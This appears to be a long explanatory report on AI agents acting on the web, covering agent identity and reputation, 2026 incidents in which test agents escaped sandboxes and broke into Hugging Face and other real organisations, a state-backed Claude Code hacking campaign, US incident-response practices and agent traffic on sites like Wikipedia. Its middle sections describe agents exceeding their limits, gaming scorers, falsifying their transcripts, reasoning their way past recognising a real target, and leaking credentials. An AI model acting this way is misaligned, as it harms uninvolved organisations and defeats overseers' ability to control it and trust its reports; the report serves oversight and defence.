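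The agency could also abandon its bad ratings and return under a new name. A marketplace can discourage this by, for example, limiting newcomers to small sales or requiring a deposit that they lose if they cheat. A $50 deposit would not deter someone who expects to steal $600. A $1,000 deposit might, but it would also keep out small honest agencies. Zhu and colleagues suggest deposits and shared blockchain records that nobody can alter later. They acknowledge that a blockchain can't determine whether the information is true. In this example, it would preserve the 100 false ratings along with the 20 genuine ones.

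Even an accurate record may describe an earlier version of the software. The postmark-mcp package, for example, turned malicious after fifteen harmless releases. A separate reputation for each version would have kept users from trusting the malicious release too quickly, but every harmless update would also start with no reputation. Attaching reputation to the developer avoids this, but it means trusting each new version because of the old ones.

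### Accountability and anonymity

False identities are harder to create if every agent has to be traceable to a person or company. In *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, a summary of the two industry coalitions' comments, Kotz argues that organisations have to be able to reconstruct failures and assign responsibility for them. Their records should show what the person wanted and what the agent did. Kotz expects that without such records, people will lose trust in agents' purchases, especially expensive ones.

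The same records can reveal a lot about the people agents work for. Goldschlag and his co-authors worried in 1996 that privacy depended partly on computer systems being separate, and that a common network for agents would make it much easier to combine records about one person. A permanent agent identity would give a reliable way to match them. If the flight agent presented the same identity at an airline, a clinic and a political website, the three could work out that the visits concerned the same person.

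An agent can be traceable without every website knowing the traveller's name. An identity provider could give the agent a different pseudonym at each site and disclose the person behind it only after a serious complaint. The sites could then not match their records by pseudonym, although a shared email address or card number would still link them. The traveller would also have to trust the provider, which would know every pseudonym and could have the list stolen.

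Anonymous credentials use cryptography to prove that a recognised provider has checked the holder, without revealing who the holder is. They can also limit each person to one pseudonym per site, which makes false ratings harder to submit while keeping honest raters anonymous. But if nobody can undo the anonymity, the victim of a fraud can't find the culprit. People can also still sell or lend their credentials.

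How much a website needs to know about an agent depends mainly on the harm a request could do. An agent that reads an airline's public fares can stay anonymous at little risk to the airline, provided it doesn't make too many requests. For a purchase, the airline needs reliable payment and someone to contact if something goes wrong, but it rarely needs an identity that other websites can recognise.

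### A correctly identified agent can still be deceived

Okta, a company that sells identity software, spent several months testing agents built on OpenClaw. According to SC Media's *Phishing the agent*, one agent was told to complete a form for a fictitious business and, without being asked, entered all its stored credentials, including passwords and a GitHub access token. Another agent gave the researchers a token for obtaining new access tokens, and only then warned them to cancel it. These cases show that agents can disclose credentials, but not how often they do, and Okta has a commercial interest in the remedy it recommends.

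In another test, the researchers simulated the theft of a Telegram account that controlled an agent. The agent refused to send them a token in the chat, but they persuaded it to post a screenshot that showed the token. Proving the agent's identity would not have helped, because the instructions came through the correct account even though someone else was using it.

The damage from a leaked credential depends on what it allows. A permanent password entered in a public form gives a stranger the whole account, while a token that expires in ten minutes and works only with a key outside the model's reach gives them almost nothing. Under the guidance from Amazon Web Services and SANS, a program outside the model also checks every tool call and refuses anything that the rules do not expressly permit. Officials have begun to limit the access they give agents. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, a security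 lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that he would not give an agent his own privileges, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026).

Narrow permissions, like a sandbox, still let the agent make bad choices within them. Suppose a false review persuades the traveller's agent that the cheapest airline has stopped flying to Lisbon, and it pays a competitor $590 instead of $450. The token, traveller, route and date are all correct, and the price is below the $600 limit, so the competitor has no reason to refuse the sale. To set a suitable lower limit, the traveller would need to know roughly what the seat should cost, which is part of what the agent was supposed to find out.

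## AI agents that entered other people's systems without permission

In 2026, AI agents also gained unauthorized access to computers belonging to companies and public bodies that had no part in the agents' work. In the best-documented cases, the agents attacked real systems while taking security tests for the companies that built them. They were not following hidden instructions from a stranger.

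### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people publish. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to attack a practice target and return a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the models without the cyber safeguards it uses in its products, to measure their full ability, and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents away from the Internet. Most of the activity that followed came from an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

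In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes how agents got out of the sandbox on 8 July and entered Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, copied four private code repositories and read parts of private datasets. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server to administrative access across several clusters of machines. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never reached the live product.

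During the attack, the agents also stored credentials and tools in a stranger's account on a storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and worked from there. Modal said that its own platform was unaffected.

Three outside researchers, two from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying why the agents did this. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received an unsolvable task by mistake.

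Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags. They did not submit them because they assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

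The first public account, published by Fortune (2026) in July, described agents that were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have considered this cheating. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's transcripts change this account, because they show that some agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. Some agents also studied how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated had small falsified passages.

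METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis of some 1,300 very long transcripts. The exact counts may therefore be wrong, but the stored messages leave little doubt that hundreds of agents took part.

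### Two months of warnings

The behaviour began on 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents it could not open and tried to bypass the restriction. On 13 May, another agent, with Internet access, used a publicly exposed Hugging Face access token to search for a missing file. By 26 May, agents were reaching the Internet without permission. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed the forbidden access and the messages between agents.

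On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. The agents carried on until 4 July, when their traffic made the internal service unavailable. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, closed the gaps they had found and let the tests resume on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the Internet again by a different route. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages.

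Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI concerned agents that were attacking the company's own systems. While investigating the alert on 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, which linked them to the intrusion. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

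### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the Internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of these runs ended in break-ins at three real organisations. In each run, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's network, in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without Internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

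Claude Opus 4.7 was given a fictional practice target whose name matched a real company's web address. In four runs, the model could not reach the practice target and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them.

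Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real Internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

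An internal research model also failed to reach its practice target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. When it found evidence that the system was unrelated to the exercise, it concluded that the system was real and stopped.

In September, after another scan, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents. The fourth involved the same testing partner and the same kind of misconfiguration as the earlier three, and the scan found no others of similar severity. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic remains most concerned about the Mythos 5 case. METR has begun an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially planned to last eight weeks.

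Anthropic started its July review on the 23rd, identified the three incidents on the 24th and sent notices on the 27th. By the time it published its findings, it had reached only two of the organisations. Neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

### The British tests and other disclosures

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a case in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 Internet access, again without the usual cyber safeguards. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live Internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

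A co-founder of the security company Mitiga lists further cases in the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of agents acting without authority during training or tests. About half reached an outside party. The co-founder thinks the true number is probably over 80, but that figure is a personal tally of company reports and other documented cases.

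The list of victims includes the Medicare portal run by Services Australia, which OpenAI's agents breached, and three companies that Google's Gemini breached in May. It also includes the US State Department's forms. The article does not describe the tasks these agents were working on, and it does not describe any Meta case separately. It also mentions an Anthropic model that sent a made-up tip to the police in Philadelphia.

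The delays varied widely:

| Case | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | First commands on its servers, 11 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face | 9 days |
| Anthropic's earliest incidents | April | Anthropic sends notices, 27 July | At least 88 days |
| Medicare portal | The breach | OpenAI notifies Australia | 84 days |
| Three companies breached by Gemini | May | Google confirms the breaches | About 4 months |
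| False tip to the police | 18 July | Anthropic discovers it | 72 days |

Hugging Face had the shortest wait, but it had discovered the attack itself. If it hadn't, OpenAI would have had no public announcement to compare with its own evidence on 20 July, and Anthropic might not have started its review that week.

### Misconfigured networks, false simulations and the pursuit of a score

Anthropic's first explanation was mainly operational. Its models had a connection that they were not supposed to have, and were told in the prompt that it did not exist. If either mistake had been avoided, some of the attacks would probably not have happened. But the British institute made no such mistake with its network, and Mythos 5 still took unauthorised actions. OpenAI's sandbox also had controls, which the agents had to defeat.

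A false belief about its surroundings explains why Claude started attacking real companies. It explains less well why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a company was real. In two of its four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which let it finish the task. By the end of August, Anthropic had identified two failures of alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) in addition to the operational failure: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

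OpenAI's agents can't have been misled in quite the same way, since many recognised that they were exceeding their task. They were trying to get passing scores on tasks they could not pass honestly, an example of specification gaming, which NIST had listed in January among the risks of agents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI too gave a mixed explanation, calling the intrusion a failure of alignment as much as of security.

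Different causes need different fixes. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the Internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. That is plausible for a model that mistakes a real company for a practice target. Stating the scope would have done less to stop OpenAI's agents, which had worked out the limits of the task and gone past them. Better remedies for those agents are to remove the impossible tasks and to stop rewarding agents for persisting by any means necessary.

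There is some evidence that newer models behave better. Of the three Claude models in Anthropic's July report, only the newest stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic is rightly cautious about this result, since each model had a different scenario and the newest stopped only after breaking in.

### When a person orders the attack

The companies running these tests did not want their agents to attack anyone, but criminals and spies use agents for that purpose, and an agent that carries out their orders is following its instructions. The best-known example is a campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025 and attributed to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases.

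Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations. It estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

Several security researchers doubted that the campaign was as new as this suggested. Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations look for the same attackers. The group had also relied largely on ordinary hacking tools, which existing defences can often detect. Outsiders have no data to check the figure of 80 to 90 per cent, and a share of the steps does not measure how much skill the people had to contribute. Anthropic itself reported that Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords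 that did not work. These are good reasons to doubt how autonomous the attacks were, but they give little reason to doubt that the attacks took place.

The group got Claude to cooperate by pretending to be a security company carrying out authorised tests. Anthropic's prompts in the 2026 evaluations also gave Claude false information about its surroundings, but by mistake. Claude had no reliable way to verify the claims in either case. A model's refusal to attack real systems therefore gives limited protection if the model accepts whatever the prompt says about which systems are real or which owners have agreed to be tested.

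### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded to the summer's events with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines an "SI control incident" to include significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit controls. The word "implicit" is important for Anthropic's cases because leaving other companies alone was plainly a condition of the test, even though the prompts did not restrict where Claude could look for the flag.

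The agencies' examples of control incidents include actions that need not involve hacking, such as unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and the misuse of physical machinery. They define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The agent's failed attempt on 8 May to get past its restrictions would probably qualify.

The definition of a control incident excludes prompt injections, because an attacker gave the instruction, and GTG-1002's campaign, because the users gave the orders. This separates agents that depart from their instructions from agents that someone has used for an attack. Existing rules for cybersecurity incidents already cover attacks on computer systems. The investigations also differ. After an injection, the operator needs to find the hostile text and its author, whereas after a control incident it needs to examine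 the model's training and check whether similar agents have done the same.

This is easier to apply after an incident than during one. According to Lebanon24 (2026), a specialist at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, objects that investigators seldom know an agent's intent while an incident is under way. At that stage they have an identity, its permissions and a log of actions. The objection is fair, but it need not delay the response, because stopping the agent, revoking its credentials and saving the logs are sensible steps whatever the cause.

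The definition is harder to apply when agents take instructions from each other. Many of the agents at Hugging Face took assignments from other agents, including one that coordinated hundreds of them. The definition allows for several agents acting together, so a request from one of them to another presumably does not count as an adversary's instruction. If an outsider had injected the first instruction, it would be much less clear how to classify the agents that received later instructions because of it.

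### The ten practices

The ten voluntary practices are meant mainly for highly capable agents that work on long tasks with little supervision. The table's descriptions draw on the agencies' document and the summary in the National Law Review.

| Practice | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Minimal access, a clear task scope, a list of permitted network destinations and a fast way to stop agents |
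| 2. Readiness of staff | Drills, severity scores, outside auditors and a decision by senior leaders that the risk is acceptable |
| 3. Monitoring | Watching the model, its harness, the host and the network, with decoys to reveal agents that have left their limits |
| 4. Protecting the monitors | Keeping agents away from logs and testing whether they can deceive or attack the monitors |
| 5. Evidence | Preserving models, environments, time-stamped logs and refused actions as far as an investigation needs them |
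| 6. Shutdown | Stopping affected agents automatically, pausing similar ones and revoking the credentials they reached |
| 7. Recovery | Rebuilding from verified copies and checking that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| 8. Affected parties | Notifying those whose systems agents compromised or exploited, and sharing timelines and transcripts |
| 9. Government | Meeting legal reporting duties and volunteering further details of incidents and near-misses |
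| 10. The public | Publishing details, where appropriate, as early as feasible |

Automatic shutdown would have made the greatest difference at OpenAI on 27 June, when responders traced an alert to a running test and let it continue. Protecting the monitors would help with the falsified transcripts. Replaying an incident against the new controls, as recommended in the recovery practice, is useful but might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had blocked the known route before it restarted the tests and the agents found another. The advice in the first practice is better suited to this problem, since it includes expecting agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

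### Do the practices help the victims?

The Mitiga executive mainly objects that the practices address only organisations that train or test agents, and possibly those that deploy them, although none of the listed victims was training or testing an agent when it was attacked. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA describes the intended readers even more narrowly and has in mind particularly those working with unreleased agents that have reduced safeguards. The executive also notes that the recommended monitoring omits identities and access tokens, through which a deployed agent does much of its work.

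Some of the practices could help victims. Practice 8 covers everyone whose systems the agents exploited, even if they were not the final target. In the Hugging Face case, that would include the owner of the storage account and Modal's customer. Under another practice, developers would set up a channel for reports from outsiders. Hugging Face had an OpenAI server name in its evidence, so a well-known contact for such questions might have put the two companies in touch sooner.

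But even a rule requiring immediate notification would apply only once the developer had discovered the incident, and by then the victim's logs may be gone. The executive points out that organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. Australia heard about the Medicare breach after 84 days, when a portal with that policy would have had six days left to save the first records. Under the same policy, a company that Gemini entered in May could have lost its records about a month before Google confirmed the breach, and Anthropic's notices of 27 July would have come too late to save the full records of any incident before 28 April.

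Victims can follow ordinary advice on incident response, because from their side the event is an intrusion, and the advice explains how to contain it whether the intruder was a person or an agent. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes separate advice, announced by the NSA on 30 April, for organisations that use agents. NIST also plans to update its general guidance on incidents and to cover autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. These documents can't give a victim the developer's transcript, which may be the only record of what the agent took and where it put it. The Mitiga executive is therefore right about the gap, though it has more to do with late discovery and voluntary disclosure than with missing instructions. A bill in the US Senate would require only large suppliers of AI to the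 Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

For now, organisations have to protect their own evidence. The executive recommends keeping logs for longer and storing them where agents can't alter them. Organisations should also check an agent's account of its own actions, given the falsified transcripts in METR's investigation.

### From tests to ordinary use

An agent in a security test is instructed to break in and lacks the safeguards of a released product. Anthropic states that its deployed safeguards would have blocked what its models did, and OpenAI states that its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Both claims are plausible, since the agents did many things that a monitor for hacking should recognise, but they are the companies' own judgements about what would have happened.

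The figure of six runs in 141,006 doesn't measure the risk in ordinary use either. Those runs were security tests, and most agents in everyday use are never told to attack anything. But a deployed agent usually has Internet access and real credentials from the start, so it can affect other people without first escaping a sandbox. In this respect the British tests are closer to ordinary use than Anthropic's.

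*What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, considered two disclosures in nine days too few to establish a pattern across the industry but enough to show that the risk was real. By October, four developers had made disclosures, which makes the behaviour look less like one company's mistake. The disclosures do not show how often agents behave this way for paying customers.

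The events of May are probably the best guide to that. One agent, assigned to fill in a spreadsheet, tried to bypass a network restriction, and another used a stranger's access token to look for a file. Nobody had told either agent to hack anything. Both were in training and had no product safeguards, but those safeguards might not catch the use of the token, because a login with a valid credential looks much like ordinary work.

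The flight agent could get into the same position. Suppose the cheapest airline's booking page keeps failing, and the agent finds an airline employee's password on a public forum. It could log in and book the seat for $450, within the traveller's limit and on the right date. The traveller would see a successful booking, and the airline would think an employee had made it. A rule against using credentials that the traveller did not supply would forbid this, and software outside the model could enforce part of it. It would also help to let the agent report that it can't get the seat and to accept that result, since much of the trouble at OpenAI began with tasks that no agent could complete.

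## The effects of agent traffic on websites and shared services

An agent can harm a website just by requesting its public pages. If an airline's booking page fails, a flight-booking agent might reload it every second until it works. Jansen and Karygiannis observed in 1999 that agents can deny service to others "unintentionally through programming errors". Agents without errors can do the same if there are enough of them. If 10,000 travellers each have an agent that checks one airline's fares once a minute, the airline receives about 167 requests a second.

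### Early rules for robots

Martijn Koster, a Web developer, published *Guidelines for Robot Writers* in 1993, when "robot" meant a program that fetched web pages automatically. He first asked programmers to consider whether they needed a robot at all. He advised those who did to name it, include a contact address in its requests, test it on their own machines and keep watch while it ran. He thought fetching one page a minute was much better than fetching one a second.

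David Eichmann, who ran an early search robot, distinguished two kinds of program in *Ethical Web Agents* (1994). A service agent gathers information for many people, for example to build a search index, while a user agent acts for one person. Eichmann wanted both kinds to have identifiable operators and to send requests at a pace that suited the server. A service agent should also share its results and respect the limits that site owners set. A user agent should rely on existing indexes where it can, so the flight agent would check a published list of fares before searching every airline's site.

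In 1994 Koster also proposed robots.txt, a file in which a site owner lists the parts of the site that robots should avoid. An airline could admit robots to its travel guides but exclude them from its fare search, where every request requires a database query. The file remained an informal convention until September 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force published it as a standard, RFC 9309. The standard states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The server will still send an excluded page to any robot that requests it, so the file works only if the robot's operator chooses to obey it.

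In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), researchers at Duke University measured how many web robots obey a site's robots.txt file. They changed the rules on their institution's websites in controlled steps and analysed 40 days of logs, which included 130 robots that identified themselves. The robots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and some kinds, including crawlers for AI search, rarely checked the file. The results show that site owners can't count on compliance, although one institution's logs can't provide a rate for the whole Web.

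Agents that act for one person often openly ignore robots.txt, the oldest way of asking robots to stay away from a website. Google and Perplexity both state in their documentation that programs fetching a page at a user's request generally disregard the file. Browsers likewise don't consult it when a person clicks a link.

### How a busy server slows down

A server can become slow well before it reaches its limit. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random, join one queue and take varying amounts of time to answer. If the server can handle *μ* requests a second and *λ* arrive, the mean response time in seconds, including the wait, is:

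1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

For a server that can handle 100 requests a second:

| Requests a second | Spare capacity | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 25 ms |
| 80 | 20 | 50 ms |
| 95 | 5 | 200 ms |
| 99 | 1 | 1,000 ms |

If agents add 35 requests a second to an ordinary load of 60, traffic rises by 58 per cent but responses take eight times as long. Above 100 requests a second, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing. With the 167 requests a second from the travellers' agents, about 4,000 requests would be waiting after one minute, and a new visitor would wait about 40 seconds.

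Agents that retry too soon add to the load on a busy server. If an agent gives up after ten seconds and tries again, its first request may still be in the queue, so the server does the work twice. A well-designed agent waits longer after each failure, perhaps one second, then two, then four.

The number of requests can also be misleading, because some take more of the server's time than others. Suppose an ordinary page takes 10 ms and a fare search takes 40 ms. Sixty ordinary pages and ten searches would use a full second of that time with only 70 requests.

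### What bots cost Wikipedia

In 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, published figures that show how crawler traffic differs from human traffic. According to Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers*, human readers tend to want the same pages at the same time. Wikimedia keeps copies of those pages in data centres near the readers, where they are cheap to deliver. Crawlers read in bulk and also request obscure pages, which have to come from the central data centre.

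Bots accounted for 65 per cent of this expensive traffic. According to IBM's *Can humans and bots share the Internet?*, this was nearly double their share of page views. If that share was 35 per cent, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's. The figures do not measure the cost of AI alone because they cover all bots, including search engine crawlers, which can also request obscure pages.

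Wikimedia attributes a 50 per cent rise since January 2024 in the bandwidth used for multimedia downloads largely to programs collecting material for AI models. This traffic leaves less capacity for sudden surges in readers. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a video of his debate with Ronald Reagan that pages loaded slowly for some users. Wikimedia's systems should have handled those viewers easily. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales, quoted in Daily Dot's *It's really not fair*, complained that donors were paying for the AI companies' traffic.

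A bug in a crawler can also be expensive for the websites it visits. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for software projects, reported in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month because a bug made it fetch the same files repeatedly. The bandwidth cost Read the Docs more than $5,000.

In October 2026, Wikimedia described activity that it linked to OpenAI's agents. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that the agents sent millions of requests, crawled millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service. Researchers, librarians and software developers use this service to search Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. Wikimedia thinks the traffic may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than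 20 hours old.

The word "may" is justified because the effect depends on when the queries arrived. If there were 300,000 spread evenly over a month, the service would have received about one every nine seconds. If the same number arrived within three hours, it would have received about 28 a second, and a single Wikidata query can require a lot of computation.

The agents also made edits without the approval Wikimedia requires for bots, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same statement. Most of the edits were in test areas that ordinary readers don't see, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, possibly to fetch data from other websites through it. Agents tried to do the same with a public notepad and failed. Others kept notes there about their tasks, though Wikimedia found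 no evidence that they used the notes to coordinate. Volunteers had to be able to trust these shared tools, and Wikimedia's staff had to work out who was using them and why.

### Crawlers and agents that act for one person

The OpenAI case doesn't fit easily into either of Eichmann's categories, since nobody has shown that the agents were building a public index or acting for customers. In ordinary traffic the two categories differ greatly in size. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for many site owners, reported in *The crawl-to-click gap* (August 2025) that about 80 per cent of AI crawling over the previous year was for training models, about 18 per cent for search and 2 per cent in response to users' requests. Its review of 2025 found that crawling in response to users' requests grew more than fifteenfold during the year, from a low starting point.

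These percentages depend on what operators disclose. Cloudflare classifies crawlers by their stated purpose, so a crawler that an operator uses for several purposes is hard to classify. An agent in the traveller's own browser may not appear in the figures, because its requests look like the traveller's.

Websites cannot always tell human visitors from bots. After Wikimedia improved its detection methods, it found that an unusual rise in apparently human traffic in May and June 2025 had come from bots imitating people. Human page views were actually 8 per cent lower than a year earlier. Wikimedia attributed the fall to changes in how people search for information, such as AI summaries that leave readers no reason to visit. A website can therefore pay to serve more traffic even as it loses readers who might donate.

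### Reports that take up people's time

The shared resource can also be human attention. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free data-transfer program that much other software relies on. For years the project paid people who found security flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), he estimated that about 20 per cent of that year's reports were worthless text produced by AI. Only about 5 per cent of all reports described a genuine vulnerability.

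Three or four members of the security team spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. One in 20 reports described a genuine vulnerability, so the team worked 30 to 240 hours for each one it found. A false report can take seconds to generate, and plausible false reports take the longest to disprove.

Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026 to remove the incentive for careless reports, but honest researchers lost them too. Some researchers had used AI well. In autumn 2025, Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find problems in curl that led to about 50 corrections. By April 2026, better agents had led to fewer worthless reports, but Stenberg described a large number of good ones, which took up hours of his day.

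### Limits and blocks

Website owners have responded with technical barriers. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) states that Wikimedia blocks or slows about 25 per cent of automated requests, up to billions a day, because they come from crawlers that ignore its policies. Wikimedia allows more requests from programs that identify themselves more reliably. Signing requests could help bots do this, although an individual researcher may find it harder than a large company to obtain a recognised identity.

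Blocking also takes effort. Jansen and Karygiannis noted that an agent has to process unwanted messages even to reject them, and the same applies to a web server. A large site can spread that work over many machines and employ people to update the rules. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) surveyed 43 libraries, archives, museums and similar institutions. It found that 39 had seen a recent increase in traffic, and 27 of those attributed it to bots collecting training data. Institutions with a problem were probably more likely to answer, so the survey may overstate how common these increases are. Many of these institutions have no staff to maintain defences against bots.

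Some blocks keep out useful robots. In August 2025 Reddit restricted the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves old versions of web pages, because AI companies were obtaining Reddit's content from the archive. The restriction also prevents the archive from preserving most new Reddit discussions for historians and journalists. Blocks also hinder researchers who collect pages to study the Web, including those who measure how AI crawlers behave.

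A block on agents can also exclude people who need them. A traveller who can't use a mouse might rely on an agent to complete an airline's form. The airline sees automated clicks and has no reliable way to tell that the traveller couldn't book without the agent. Visual puzzles meant to exclude bots have long excluded blind people as well.

### Puzzles, payments and decoys

A proof-of-work page makes the visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before the server delivers anything that takes a lot of resources to serve. In Anubis, a free program released in 2025, the browser searches for a number that, combined with a text from the server, produces a hash beginning with a required number of zeros. If the hash must begin with four hexadecimal zeros, each attempt has a 1 in 16⁴ chance of success, so the browser needs 65,536 attempts on average, while the server can check the answer by computing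 a single hash.

On a laptop that makes 500,000 attempts a second, the puzzle takes about 0.13 seconds. An old phone that makes 20,000 attempts a second takes more than three seconds, and a browser without JavaScript cannot solve it. The puzzle therefore most affects people with old equipment or unusual browsers.

A crawler also has to solve the puzzle only once to receive a cookie, which is valid for a week by default. If it then fetches 10,000 pages, it has averaged fewer than seven attempts at the puzzle per page. The method works against simple crawlers that don't run JavaScript or that discard their cookies, but a patient operator can easily get past it.

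Sites could charge crawlers in proportion to their use. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system in which a site quotes a crawler a price, and the crawler either pays or doesn't get the page. At one cent per page, an agent searching for flights could read 30 pages for 30 cents, while a company that crawled ten million would pay $100,000. A graduate student who needed a million pages for a study would owe $10,000, so the system needs exemptions, and someone has to decide who qualifies. Crawlers that pass as human visitors would also avoid paying. Wikimedia instead keeps its pages free and sells companies, including Google, a separate service for heavy use.

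The scans of the public Web found that other sites use text to deter or mislead agents. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth leads crawlers that ignore a site's rules through a series of generated decoy pages. Such traps waste the crawler's resources, but the site also has to deliver the decoys, which can mislead an agent working for a real customer. If a site hides the text only by matching its colour to the background, a screen reader may read it aloud to a blind visitor.

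### Amazon v. Perplexity

Sites that use any of these barriers assume that they may turn an agent away. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been arguing in court since November 2025 over whether a site may do so when its own customer sent the agent.

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the customer's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. When a customer asks the Assistant to shop on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. Comet did not identify the agent in its user-agent string, the line of text in which a browser describes itself, so Amazon could not easily block it.

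In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and so interfering with Amazon's management of security risks. Amazon cited reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection. It also had a commercial reason to exclude even a safe agent, though that doesn't make its security concern false. Perplexity told the court that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* puts Amazon's advertising revenue for 2025 at about $68.6 billion and notes that the company was building its own shopping assistant.

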